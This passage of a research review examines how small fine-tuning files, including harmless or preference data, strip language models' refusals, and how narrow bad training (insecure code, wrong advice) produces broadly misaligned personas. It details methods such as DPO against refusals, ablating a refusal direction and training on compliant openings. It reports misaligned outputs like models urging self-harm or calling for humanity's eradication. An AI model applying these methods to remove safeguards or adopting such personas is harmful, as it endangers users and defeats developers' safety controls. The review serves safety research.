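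Microsoft's results also suggest that LlamaGuard-3 can count a broken model's answers as successful attacks. For comparison, Russinovich and colleagues tested public copies of the models that other people had altered by a different method. One of these, a Ministral model with 14 billion weights, was clearly broken, with scores of 24.5 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing, and 1.7 percent on school mathematics. LlamaGuard-3 still counted about 90 percent of its AdvBench answers as successful attacks. The model scored zero on Sorry-Bench and 0.8 on StrongREJECT, which use different judges. The three LlamaGuard scores therefore deserve less weight than the other two. The main finding still holds, because the models trained on one prompt also scored much higher on Sorry-Bench and StrongREJECT and mostly kept their abilities. But their score of 59 on StrongREJECT may reflect useful compliance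 more accurately than their 89 on AdvBench.

Faulty judges cannot account for the 2023 findings either. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, one researcher labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them, and Yang and colleagues checked by hand the answers that a simple filter had not sorted. Both groups still found rates near 95 percent or above.

These rates can't be used to rank the models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate the same quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares the two-year survival of one group of patients with the three-year survival of another. They discuss only attacks through prompts, but their point also applies to fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top score for harm. Zhan and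 colleagues also counted answers that came with a warning, and they had only 59 test requests, so each one was worth 1.7 percentage points. The rates of 94.9 percent for GPT-4 and 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo are therefore not evidence that GPT-4 was easier to attack.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model complies with a request one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, a user who asks ten times has a chance of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent, of getting at least one answer. A low compliance rate on a test that makes each request only once may therefore understate the risk.

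### Compliance and real harm

Even if compliance is judged perfectly, the attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do. Some of the forbidden requests are barely dangerous. The original GPT-4 complied with four of Zhan and colleagues' 59 requests: one for tax advice, one for an article promoting gambling, and two for emails promoting payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. Writing one of those emails raises the success rate as much as explaining how to culture a toxin.

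The answers may also be wrong. Human reviewers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were told to judge whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. Yang and colleagues had two annotators grade severity, and they rated 76 percent of the altered Llama model's answers as extremely harmful, but such ratings don't test whether the answers work. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess how realistic or serious each harm would be, and that doing so would require experts in each field.

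The compliance rates are consistent with the sceptical position and with what Thinking Machines found about its own models. They show how much of a safeguard has gone, but the usefulness of the information it protected depends on the model. A 7-billion-weight model from 2023 that complies with a request for help with a weapon may contain very little information about weapons.

### Which results concern models still in service

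The hosted models of 2023 are largely out of use, since OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026. The results for them still show that a paying customer could remove a model's refusals through an ordinary service, but they don't show what such a customer could do today. Nobody can recall the copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded, so an altered copy of Llama 2 will still run as well as it ever did, even though the model is obsolete.

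The Microsoft study is the most relevant to current products, because hosted services still let customers fine-tune some of the same models in 2026, such as gpt-oss-20b at Microsoft and Llama 3.1 at AWS. But Russinovich and colleagues had complete control over the training of their copies. In May 2026 Microsoft's service did not offer reinforcement fine-tuning for gpt-oss-20b, so a customer could not have repeated the experiment there just by uploading a file.

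None of these four studies tested a hosted model newer than GPT-4. The closest evidence for later models comes from Yoon and colleagues, who used ten preference pairs on OpenAI models that customers could still train in 2026.

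## Why training on a few examples weakens refusals generally

Training on small sets of examples has weakened refusals on subjects the examples didn't cover, even though ten examples can't teach a model how to write malware, commit fraud and culture a toxin. The usual explanation is that a model learns a general tendency to refuse, which some requests trigger more strongly than others, rather than a separate refusal for each subject. Training that weakens this tendency on one kind of request therefore weakens it on other kinds too.

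### A toy model of refusal

The following toy model illustrates the idea with invented numbers. Every request gets a refusal score

$$s = b + 5h,$$

where $h$ is 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one, and $b$ is a general readiness to refuse that is the same for all requests. A logistic function turns the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose $b$ starts at −3, and a firm that is tired of over-refusal trains the model until $b$ is −7.

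| Request | Refused when $b = -3$ | Refused when $b = -7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless ($h = 0$) | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmful ($h = 1$) | 88% | 12% |

In both rows, the odds of a refusal fall by a factor of about 55. Refusals of harmless requests were already rare, so the firm sees an improvement of less than five percentage points. Refusals of harmful requests fall by 76 points, which the firm won't notice unless it tests the model on harmful requests. The model still separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before, because the 5 hasn't changed.

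The firm would have been better off with a model that had $b = -7$ and a 9 in place of the 5, which would refuse 0.1 percent of harmless requests and 88 percent of harmful ones. But training on harmless requests alone can't produce that model. For those requests $h$ is 0, so the number in front of $h$ has no effect on the score, and training changes only $b$.

Real requests are not always clearly safe or clearly harmful. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025), a study of over-refusal, found that in the internal activity of Llama-2-7b-chat, harmless requests with alarming wording lay between the clearly safe requests and the harmful ones. In the toy model, such a request might have $h = 0.5$. The model would refuse it 38 percent of the time before the training and 1 percent afterwards, which is the improvement a firm complaining of over-refusal wants.

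The toy model also predicts that training only on refusals will make a model refuse too much. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports such a test, with about 700 training examples for each of 30 combinations of a model and a category of harm. The trained models refused 93 to 100 percent of harmful prompts, but also 18.6 to 99.2 percent of harmless ones.

### An ordinary attempt to reduce over-refusal

Yoon and colleagues used preference training to reduce over-refusal in Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model. On 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a collection designed to reveal over-refusal, the model's refusals fell from 22 to one. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 11.3 to 87.3 percent.

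The training prompts also came from XSTest, so the fall to 0.4 percent may partly reflect memorization. Memorization can't explain the change on the harmful requests, which came from a different collection.

These percentages resemble the toy model's because the toy numbers were a convenient imitation of them, so the resemblance isn't evidence. A better check comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals. If a model refuses a share $H$ of unsafe requests and a share $F$ of safe ones, its discrimination $d'$ and its bias $c$ are

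$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher $c$ means fewer refusals of every kind. That study varied the standing instructions given to models and found, as its title says, that they affected bias more than discrimination.

The same formulas give rough estimates for the Llama result if we count every harmful request the model didn't comply with as refused. Bias rose from about 0.1 to 1.9, and discrimination fell from about 2.6 to 1.5. The larger change was in the general readiness to refuse, as the toy model assumes, but the model also seems to have become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. The estimated drop in discrimination is uncertain because it depends heavily on a single refused prompt out of 250.

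In a separate experiment, Yoon and colleagues used ten harmless preference pairs to train the four OpenAI models that customers could train this way. The table gives their results in percent, with the starting compliance rates calculated from the multiples they report.

| Model | Harmful compliance | School mathematics | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 59.1 | 86.3 → 92.2 | 91.1 → 82.3 |
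| GPT-4.1 | 7 → 70.2 | 80.0 → 80.4 | 92.8 → 87.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 → 54.8 | 85.3 → 86.4 | 91.3 → 88.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6 → 81.7 | 82.5 → 76.7 | 85.6 → 75.7 |

The models kept most of their abilities, although all four became worse at following precise instructions. GPT-5-mini judged the answers and appears to have been adequate for this task. On a sample of 288 answers, it agreed with each of two human annotators more than 81 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 76 percent of the time.

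Yoon and colleagues trained open-weight models on one, five or ten pairs, and harmful compliance rose quickly to similarly high levels in all three cases. This makes sense if every pair shifts the same $b$, because repeating one pair can then have much the same effect as training on ten. It would be surprising if each pair instead taught the model something about its own subject.

### Why preference training pushes refusals down

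Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human preferences (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*). For one preference pair, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

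Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the frozen copy of the starting model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function from the toy model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss falls toward zero as the gap widens. With a large $\beta$, a small departure from the starting model is enough to make the loss small.

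The expression in square brackets measures how much the gap between the two answers has changed from the starting model. It begins at zero, where the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The software can widen the gap by making the preferred answer more likely, the rejected answer less likely, or both. When a firm trains against over-refusal, the preferred answer is a helpful one and the rejected answer is a refusal.

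Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer is a single token and $\beta$ is 1. The model already gives the helpful answer a probability of 0.95 and the refusal a probability of 0.01. Raising the helpful answer's probability to 1, the maximum, would widen the gap by only $\log(1/0.95) = 0.05$ and reduce the loss to 0.67. Making the refusal a hundred times less likely would widen the gap by $\log 100 = 4.6$ and reduce the loss to 0.01, and lowering its probability further would keep widening the gap without limit.

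The gradient, which gives the direction of each update, leads to the same result. A model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss raises the helpful answer's score and lowers the refusal's score by equal amounts. If each score moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the helpful answer's probability rises by only about $0.06\varepsilon$, because that probability is already close to 1, while the logarithm of the refusal's probability falls by about $1.94\varepsilon$. About 97 percent of the initial widening of the gap therefore comes from the refusal becoming less likely.

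A user won't notice that refusals have become a hundred times rarer on a harmless prompt that the model would have answered anyway. The user would notice the change on harmful prompts, which the model used to be likely to refuse, if training makes refusals rarer by changing a part of the model that all refusals share. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because a model with enough weights could in principle learn to avoid refusing on just the ten prompts in the file.

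When Yoon and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B, the loss on the preferred answers stayed low, as one would expect if those answers were already likely. The rejected refusals became steadily less probable, and refusals of harmful requests that weren't in the training data became less probable along with them. In a control experiment with GPT-4o in which the rejected answers were not refusals, harmful compliance reached 21 percent instead of 59, so most of the effect depended on training against refusals.

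The researchers also used cosine similarity to compare the direction of the training updates with the directions that would make the model answer or refuse harmful requests. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Training | Similarity to answering harmful requests | Similarity to refusing them |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.158 | −0.135 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on harmless answers | 0.072 | 0.009 |

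These values are small but meaningful, since two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions would have a similarity very close to zero. The most important difference is in the last column. Preference training pushed the model away from refusing harmful requests, while this version of supervised fine-tuning, which contained no refusals to push against, had little direct effect on those refusals.

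DPO can also weaken refusals when it is meant to strengthen them. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability shifts to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals over other answers, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They trace the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations. In a simpler experiment, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Yoon and colleagues' model didn't fail this way, since its preferred answers stayed likely, but this is another reason not to judge a preference file's effect by its stated aim.

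### Where in an answer safety training acts

Refusals tend to begin with a few standard phrases. When Llama-2-7B-Chat received 330 harmful requests, 96.1 percent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tests whether safety training changes much beyond these openings.

They compared two safety-trained models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the corresponding base models, which had learned to predict text but hadn't had safety training. They took a collection of harmful answers and measured, at each position $k$, how differently the two versions would continue the answer:

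$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

In this formula, $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that position, and $v$ runs over every token that could come next. The formula gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two versions give the same probabilities. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once an answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

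Two further tests support this reading. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent for Llama 2, and from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent for Gemma, depending on the phrase. This worked without safety training because "I cannot" seldom comes before detailed help in ordinary English. Conversely, when Llama-2-7B-Chat was given the start of a compliant answer, it went on to produce harmful content in roughly half the cases.

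Safety training can be this shallow because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token of a harmful answer has a probability near zero, so does the whole answer, even if every later token would follow with near certainty. Human writers don't normally produce examples in which an assistant gives half of a dangerous answer and then refuses. A model trained on its own outputs also seldom gets halfway through a harmful answer once it has learned to open with a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that both supervised training and DPO change late tokens little when those tokens follow predictably from earlier ones.

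If a model's safeguards are shallow, fine-tuning should remove them quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful compliance rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The loss, the gradients and the change in the model's probabilities were all largest at the first few tokens.

The pattern was similar with harmless data. Training on database queries raised harmful compliance to 13.6 percent after ten updates and 14.9 percent after more than 600. Training on summaries of conversations raised it to 22.1 percent and then 25.5 percent. Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause was the cheerful opening that chat models learn, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The training data went straight to the answer, so the first updates had to greatly change the model's predictions for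 the first few tokens. These large changes may have disturbed the refusal openings as well. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits the early rise in compliance, and a loss that protects the early tokens also prevented most of the damage.

Shallow refusals can't be the whole explanation, however. Qi and colleagues made a version of Llama 2 with deeper refusals, and training on harmful examples still broke it, though in several cases less severely. Safeguards also don't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly in total as the standard form, and a large difference remained between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports differences from the base model deep into the answer. The measurements on Llama 2 and Gemma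 may therefore describe newer models poorly.

### Refusal as a direction inside the model

A model represents each token at each layer as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that in each of 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, one direction in this space largely controlled refusal.

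To find it, they gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations after the end of the instruction, just before the answer begins. They averaged each group and took the difference,

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}},$$

at every layer and several token positions, then chose the candidate that controlled refusals best with the least side effect. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that such information could be dangerous.

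Adding the direction to a real model has roughly the same effect as raising $b$ in the toy model. Removing it is more drastic, because the direction also carries much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which the toy model represents as $5h$. If refusals on many subjects depend on one direction, training on a few examples that push against it could weaken all of them.

Later work has complicated this picture. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

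Even so, different directions may have much the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived 11 directions from different reasons for declining, including danger, missing information and requests that a language model can't physically carry out. The directions were distinct, typically with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing three models along almost any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said it didn't understand. This is good support for a shared $b$, although many of the pushes were strong enough to make the models refuse nearly everything, which would hide smaller differences between directions.

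*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives the main evidence against treating all refusals alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for refusals of harmful requests was much the same across tasks, but the direction for over-refusals varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. The two had a cosine similarity of only 0.41. Removing the general direction reduced proper refusals more than mistaken ones, while task-specific adjustments eliminated over-refusal with less damage. If this holds more widely, a firm could reduce over-refusals without the loss that Yoon and colleagues observed, but it would need a more selective method than training against refusals in general.

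### How the explanations fit together

The token measurements and the refusal direction are compatible and may describe the same event. Arditi and colleagues found their direction in the activations just before the answer starts. Those activations determine the first token, and the first few tokens largely determine whether the rest is a refusal. On both accounts, safety training leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place and controls access to it at a narrow point.

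The model's internal recognition of harm also seems to survive. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations signalled harmful content more clearly as a harmful answer went on, but the signal was strong only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore keep writing an answer that its activations mark as harmful.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary examples with no harmful content raised its harmful compliance from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. When they decoded the activations layer by layer, the tendency toward refusal words still grew in the later layers, but the tendency toward compliant words had become stronger. In another version of the model, given extra safety training before the ordinary examples, starting each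 answer with an apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent with no further training. That model could evidently still refuse once the first tokens pointed toward refusal.

Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the last layers. When they copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, it regained 96.9 percent of its preference for refusal words. But very little happens between the final layer and the choice of a token, so this swap would restore most of the preference wherever the damage began. Their measurements of the weights are better evidence. After the training, the last layer's sensitivity to small changes had risen about elevenfold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions. The training also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0, so some of the lost refusals may be due to more general damage.

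The token measurements show where in an answer refusals are fragile, but not why training on one subject should change how answers about another begin. A shared direction explains the spread across subjects, but it was found in finished models, and removing a direction by hand doesn't show that fine-tuning weakens refusals in the same way. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) addresses this more directly by tracking how the direction turns during instruction training, and reports that holding it steady reduces the damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) points out that training could also leave the direction where it is and move the activations of harmful requests away from it. Counting refusals alone would not distinguish these two changes.

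Neither account predicts how much a given harmless file will weaken refusals. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on conversation summaries raised Llama 2's harmful compliance from 1.5 to 23.4 percent, but the same data raised Gemma's only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. Gemma's training used smaller updates, which may explain part of the difference. Conflict between the training examples and the model's safety training doesn't fully explain the damage either. Guo and colleagues picked 100 ordinary examples whose updates conflicted least with safety training, and harmful compliance still rose above 52 percent in every version of Llama they tried, though random examples usually did more damage.

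*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of such cases. In this theory, training can begin in a direction that doesn't affect safety and still curve into one that does, and the damage grows as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16. The theory might describe gradual damage over a long run, but it is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' finding that most of the damage came in the first ten updates.

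The evidence on LoRA adapters is also divided. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 100 ordinary examples, its harmful compliance was 2.4 percent with an adapter and 75.4 percent with full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the adapter figure rose to 44.8 percent. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite with preference training on the same family of models, where harmful compliance was 84.6 percent with an adapter and 63.3 percent with full fine-tuning. An adapter may limit damage that is a side effect of learning something else, but do little when the loss itself rewards fewer refusals. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and their training differed in other ways.

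## Whether narrow examples can change a model's general character

A model that has lost its refusals will help with a crime when asked, while a model whose character has changed may recommend a crime in response to a harmless request. One change can occur without much of the other. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, but they saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, one of the collections of harmful requests that Microsoft used.

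### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this kind of change in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), their training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw.

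In a control, training on secure code did not have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that training on the same flawed code mostly didn't either when the data presented it as material for a security course. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. In the harmful version, the user wanted ordinary code and got a vulnerability without warning.

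To measure the effect, researchers usually have another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. By this measure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions, but 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight were selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so 6 percent is the fairer estimate. Newer models were not necessarily safer, as *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50 percent for GPT-4.1.

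Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these subjects, but not after training on correct ones. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment can't just be the loss of refusals.

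In open-weight models, the results depend heavily on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 such models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned both times. Training on bad advice can misalign much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, while 99 percent of its answers were coherent. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's review, Chua and colleagues found the same contrast within a single model, Qwen3-32B, which showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42 percent after training on bad medical advice.

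### How many examples it takes

The insecure-code experiment used 6,000 examples, and nothing in it suggests that ten would have had the same effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of their models during training, which gives a rough idea of how much data the effect needs. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the last saved version without a significant change had processed about 1,000 to 4,600 examples (8 to 36 updates of 128 examples each). By then the models had learned, on average, 93 percent of the coding task. Misalignment appeared with fewer bad examples when the data were advice. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment in GPT-4o when 1,500 of 6,000 health answers were wrong, whereas with code it took 4,500.

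These counts are approximate, because some examples matter much more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that removing a fifth of the bad examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. A well-chosen small file might therefore change a model more than a larger random one, though nobody has shown how small it could be.

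Much smaller files can change a model's persona if every example fits the same persona. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model took on a 19th-century persona even on subjects unrelated to birds. Nothing in the file was harmful or even false by the standards of 1838. Such names are much more likely to appear in an old book than in a modern conversation, and training on them seems to have made the model more likely to adopt the old book's whole manner.

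The same researchers produced another persona with only 90 examples, which were facts that were innocuous individually but together implied a particular character. After training on these examples alone, the persona appeared in general use. When the researchers added benign examples, it appeared only in response to a trigger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists facts of this kind among the data that have caused emergent misalignment.

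These results bear most directly on few-example personalization, since 90 and 208 examples are ordinary sizes for a customer's file, but they may not carry over to weaker models. Betley and colleagues found that the bird names had a much weaker effect in open-weight models. When Clarke and colleagues trained two small models on 600 archaic-name examples, at most 10 percent of the answers showed the persona, according to an automated judge they considered lenient. Adding modern bird names raised the share considerably. Qi and colleagues' ten identity-changing examples are the closest thing to a smaller file, but they measured compliance with forbidden requests, not behaviour on harmless ones.

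Even fewer examples can be enough without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight examples of bad advice into the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked it unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers more often than when the same text appeared as documents for it to consult, by 30 percentage points for financial advice and nearly 32 points for advice on extreme sports. The effect remained on a stricter list of questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, and human reviewers who didn't know which condition they were reading confirmed it. For financial advice, the difference was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, where the model refused more often.

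But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect, so it isn't a general property of current models. An effect from eight examples in the prompt is also weak evidence of what the same examples would do in training. The effect may come from the model's tendency to continue a pattern, and training on the examples wouldn't necessarily reproduce it.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data by becoming harmful in general or by becoming harmful only on medical questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that models would become harmful in general.

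Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. Ordinary training doesn't find the narrow solution, so they produced it for comparison by adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which discourages training from changing the model's predictions. The general solution reached a lower loss and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various training schedules but found no strong case of a run that fitted the narrow data just as well while keeping better alignment elsewhere.

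The link between narrow learning and broad change can even be regular enough to predict. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares the share of answers that show a trained persona on the training subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the share on another subject, $p_{\text{out}}$. In many cases the two follow

$$z(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,z(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $z$ again converts a share into a point on the normal curve, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that pair of subjects. Restricting the training with a low-rank adapter or with a penalty on large weights largely left this line in place. The persona spread less, but mainly because the model had learned less of it.

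Wang and colleagues think the original training taught the model many characters, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens one of them, which could explain why the general solution might be easier. They looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, then artificially raised each one to see how the model's behavior changed.

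Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, which the researchers called the toxic persona, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others respond to sarcasm, particularly sarcastic bad advice. The toxic persona also became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the models' measured misalignment was still zero. Testing a model's answers can therefore miss an internal change associated with misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. Raising a single one produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

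Nadaf tested whether such a persona exists before the fine-tuning. He had the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. The differences for four unrelated topics shared a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the unmodified model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent. Removing them throughout training on bad advice cut the rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference.

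The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which left it nothing to generalize from. The first result is better evidence because it shows that the model already had the components of a broadly harmful character before it was given any bad examples.

The persona account also offers an explanation for the security-course control. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's code is probably malicious, while a teacher who supplies one on request is not, so the two files suggest different characters. Nadaf found some support for this in the first training update, where the insecure code moved the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the educational version did. By the end of training the difference had vanished or reversed, with the insecure-code models giving misaligned answers 1.8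 to 5.2 percent of the time and the educational ones 4.5 to 8.0 percent. The security-course control, one of two behind the original finding, therefore did not replicate in this model, which is much smaller than GPT-4o and reacts weakly to insecure code.

A single evil character doesn't explain all the evidence either. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment spread more readily between subjects than between kinds of task. Training on bad tutoring in one subject affected tutoring in other subjects more than it affected critiques or summaries in the same subject. This may be partly because a summary leaves less room for harm than advice does. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code tended to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give more bad advice. Several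 personas, mixed in proportions that depend on the training file, would explain this better than one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. In its experiments, models that had been trained on harmful data gave answers closer to the extremes of the scale when they filled in questionnaires in the role of various people.

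The two main explanations are compatible, because a ready-made persona could be why the general solution is easy to learn. But the evidence for each comes from different models and data, and Domingues and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet test them properly against each other.

### The sceptical case

Some reported misalignment rates are low enough that how they are measured matters. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored the same answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on the judge and on whether an answer exactly at the threshold counted. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9 percent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5 percent after training on scatological themes. These rates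 are about as high as GPT-4o's 6 percent on the 48 questions, but the models and judges differ, so one can't simply subtract one rate from the other.

The harmless-data results could mean that even harmless oddities corrupt a model's character slightly, or that any unusual training produces a few answers that a judge dislikes. Gupta and colleagues lean toward the second reading and want researchers to treat such rates as a baseline. Either way, the baseline is too low to explain rates of 40 percent, and it doesn't explain why the correct-advice versions of Wang and colleagues' data left GPT-4o aligned. Domingues and colleagues similarly trained eight open-weight models on 12 bad datasets and on good answers to the same prompts, and the good answers caused almost no misalignment.

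Another objection is that the models may be broken rather than malicious. The usual scoring rule excludes nonsense, but an answer that scores 50 for coherence can still be muddled, and a muddled answer to a medical question may well be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues complain that few studies test a wide range of abilities before and after the training. The objection is somewhat plausible for models trained on data written by people, since Wang and colleagues found that such data made GPT-4o misaligned only when it had also become slightly incoherent. It is much less plausible for the bad-advice models that remained 99 percent coherent.

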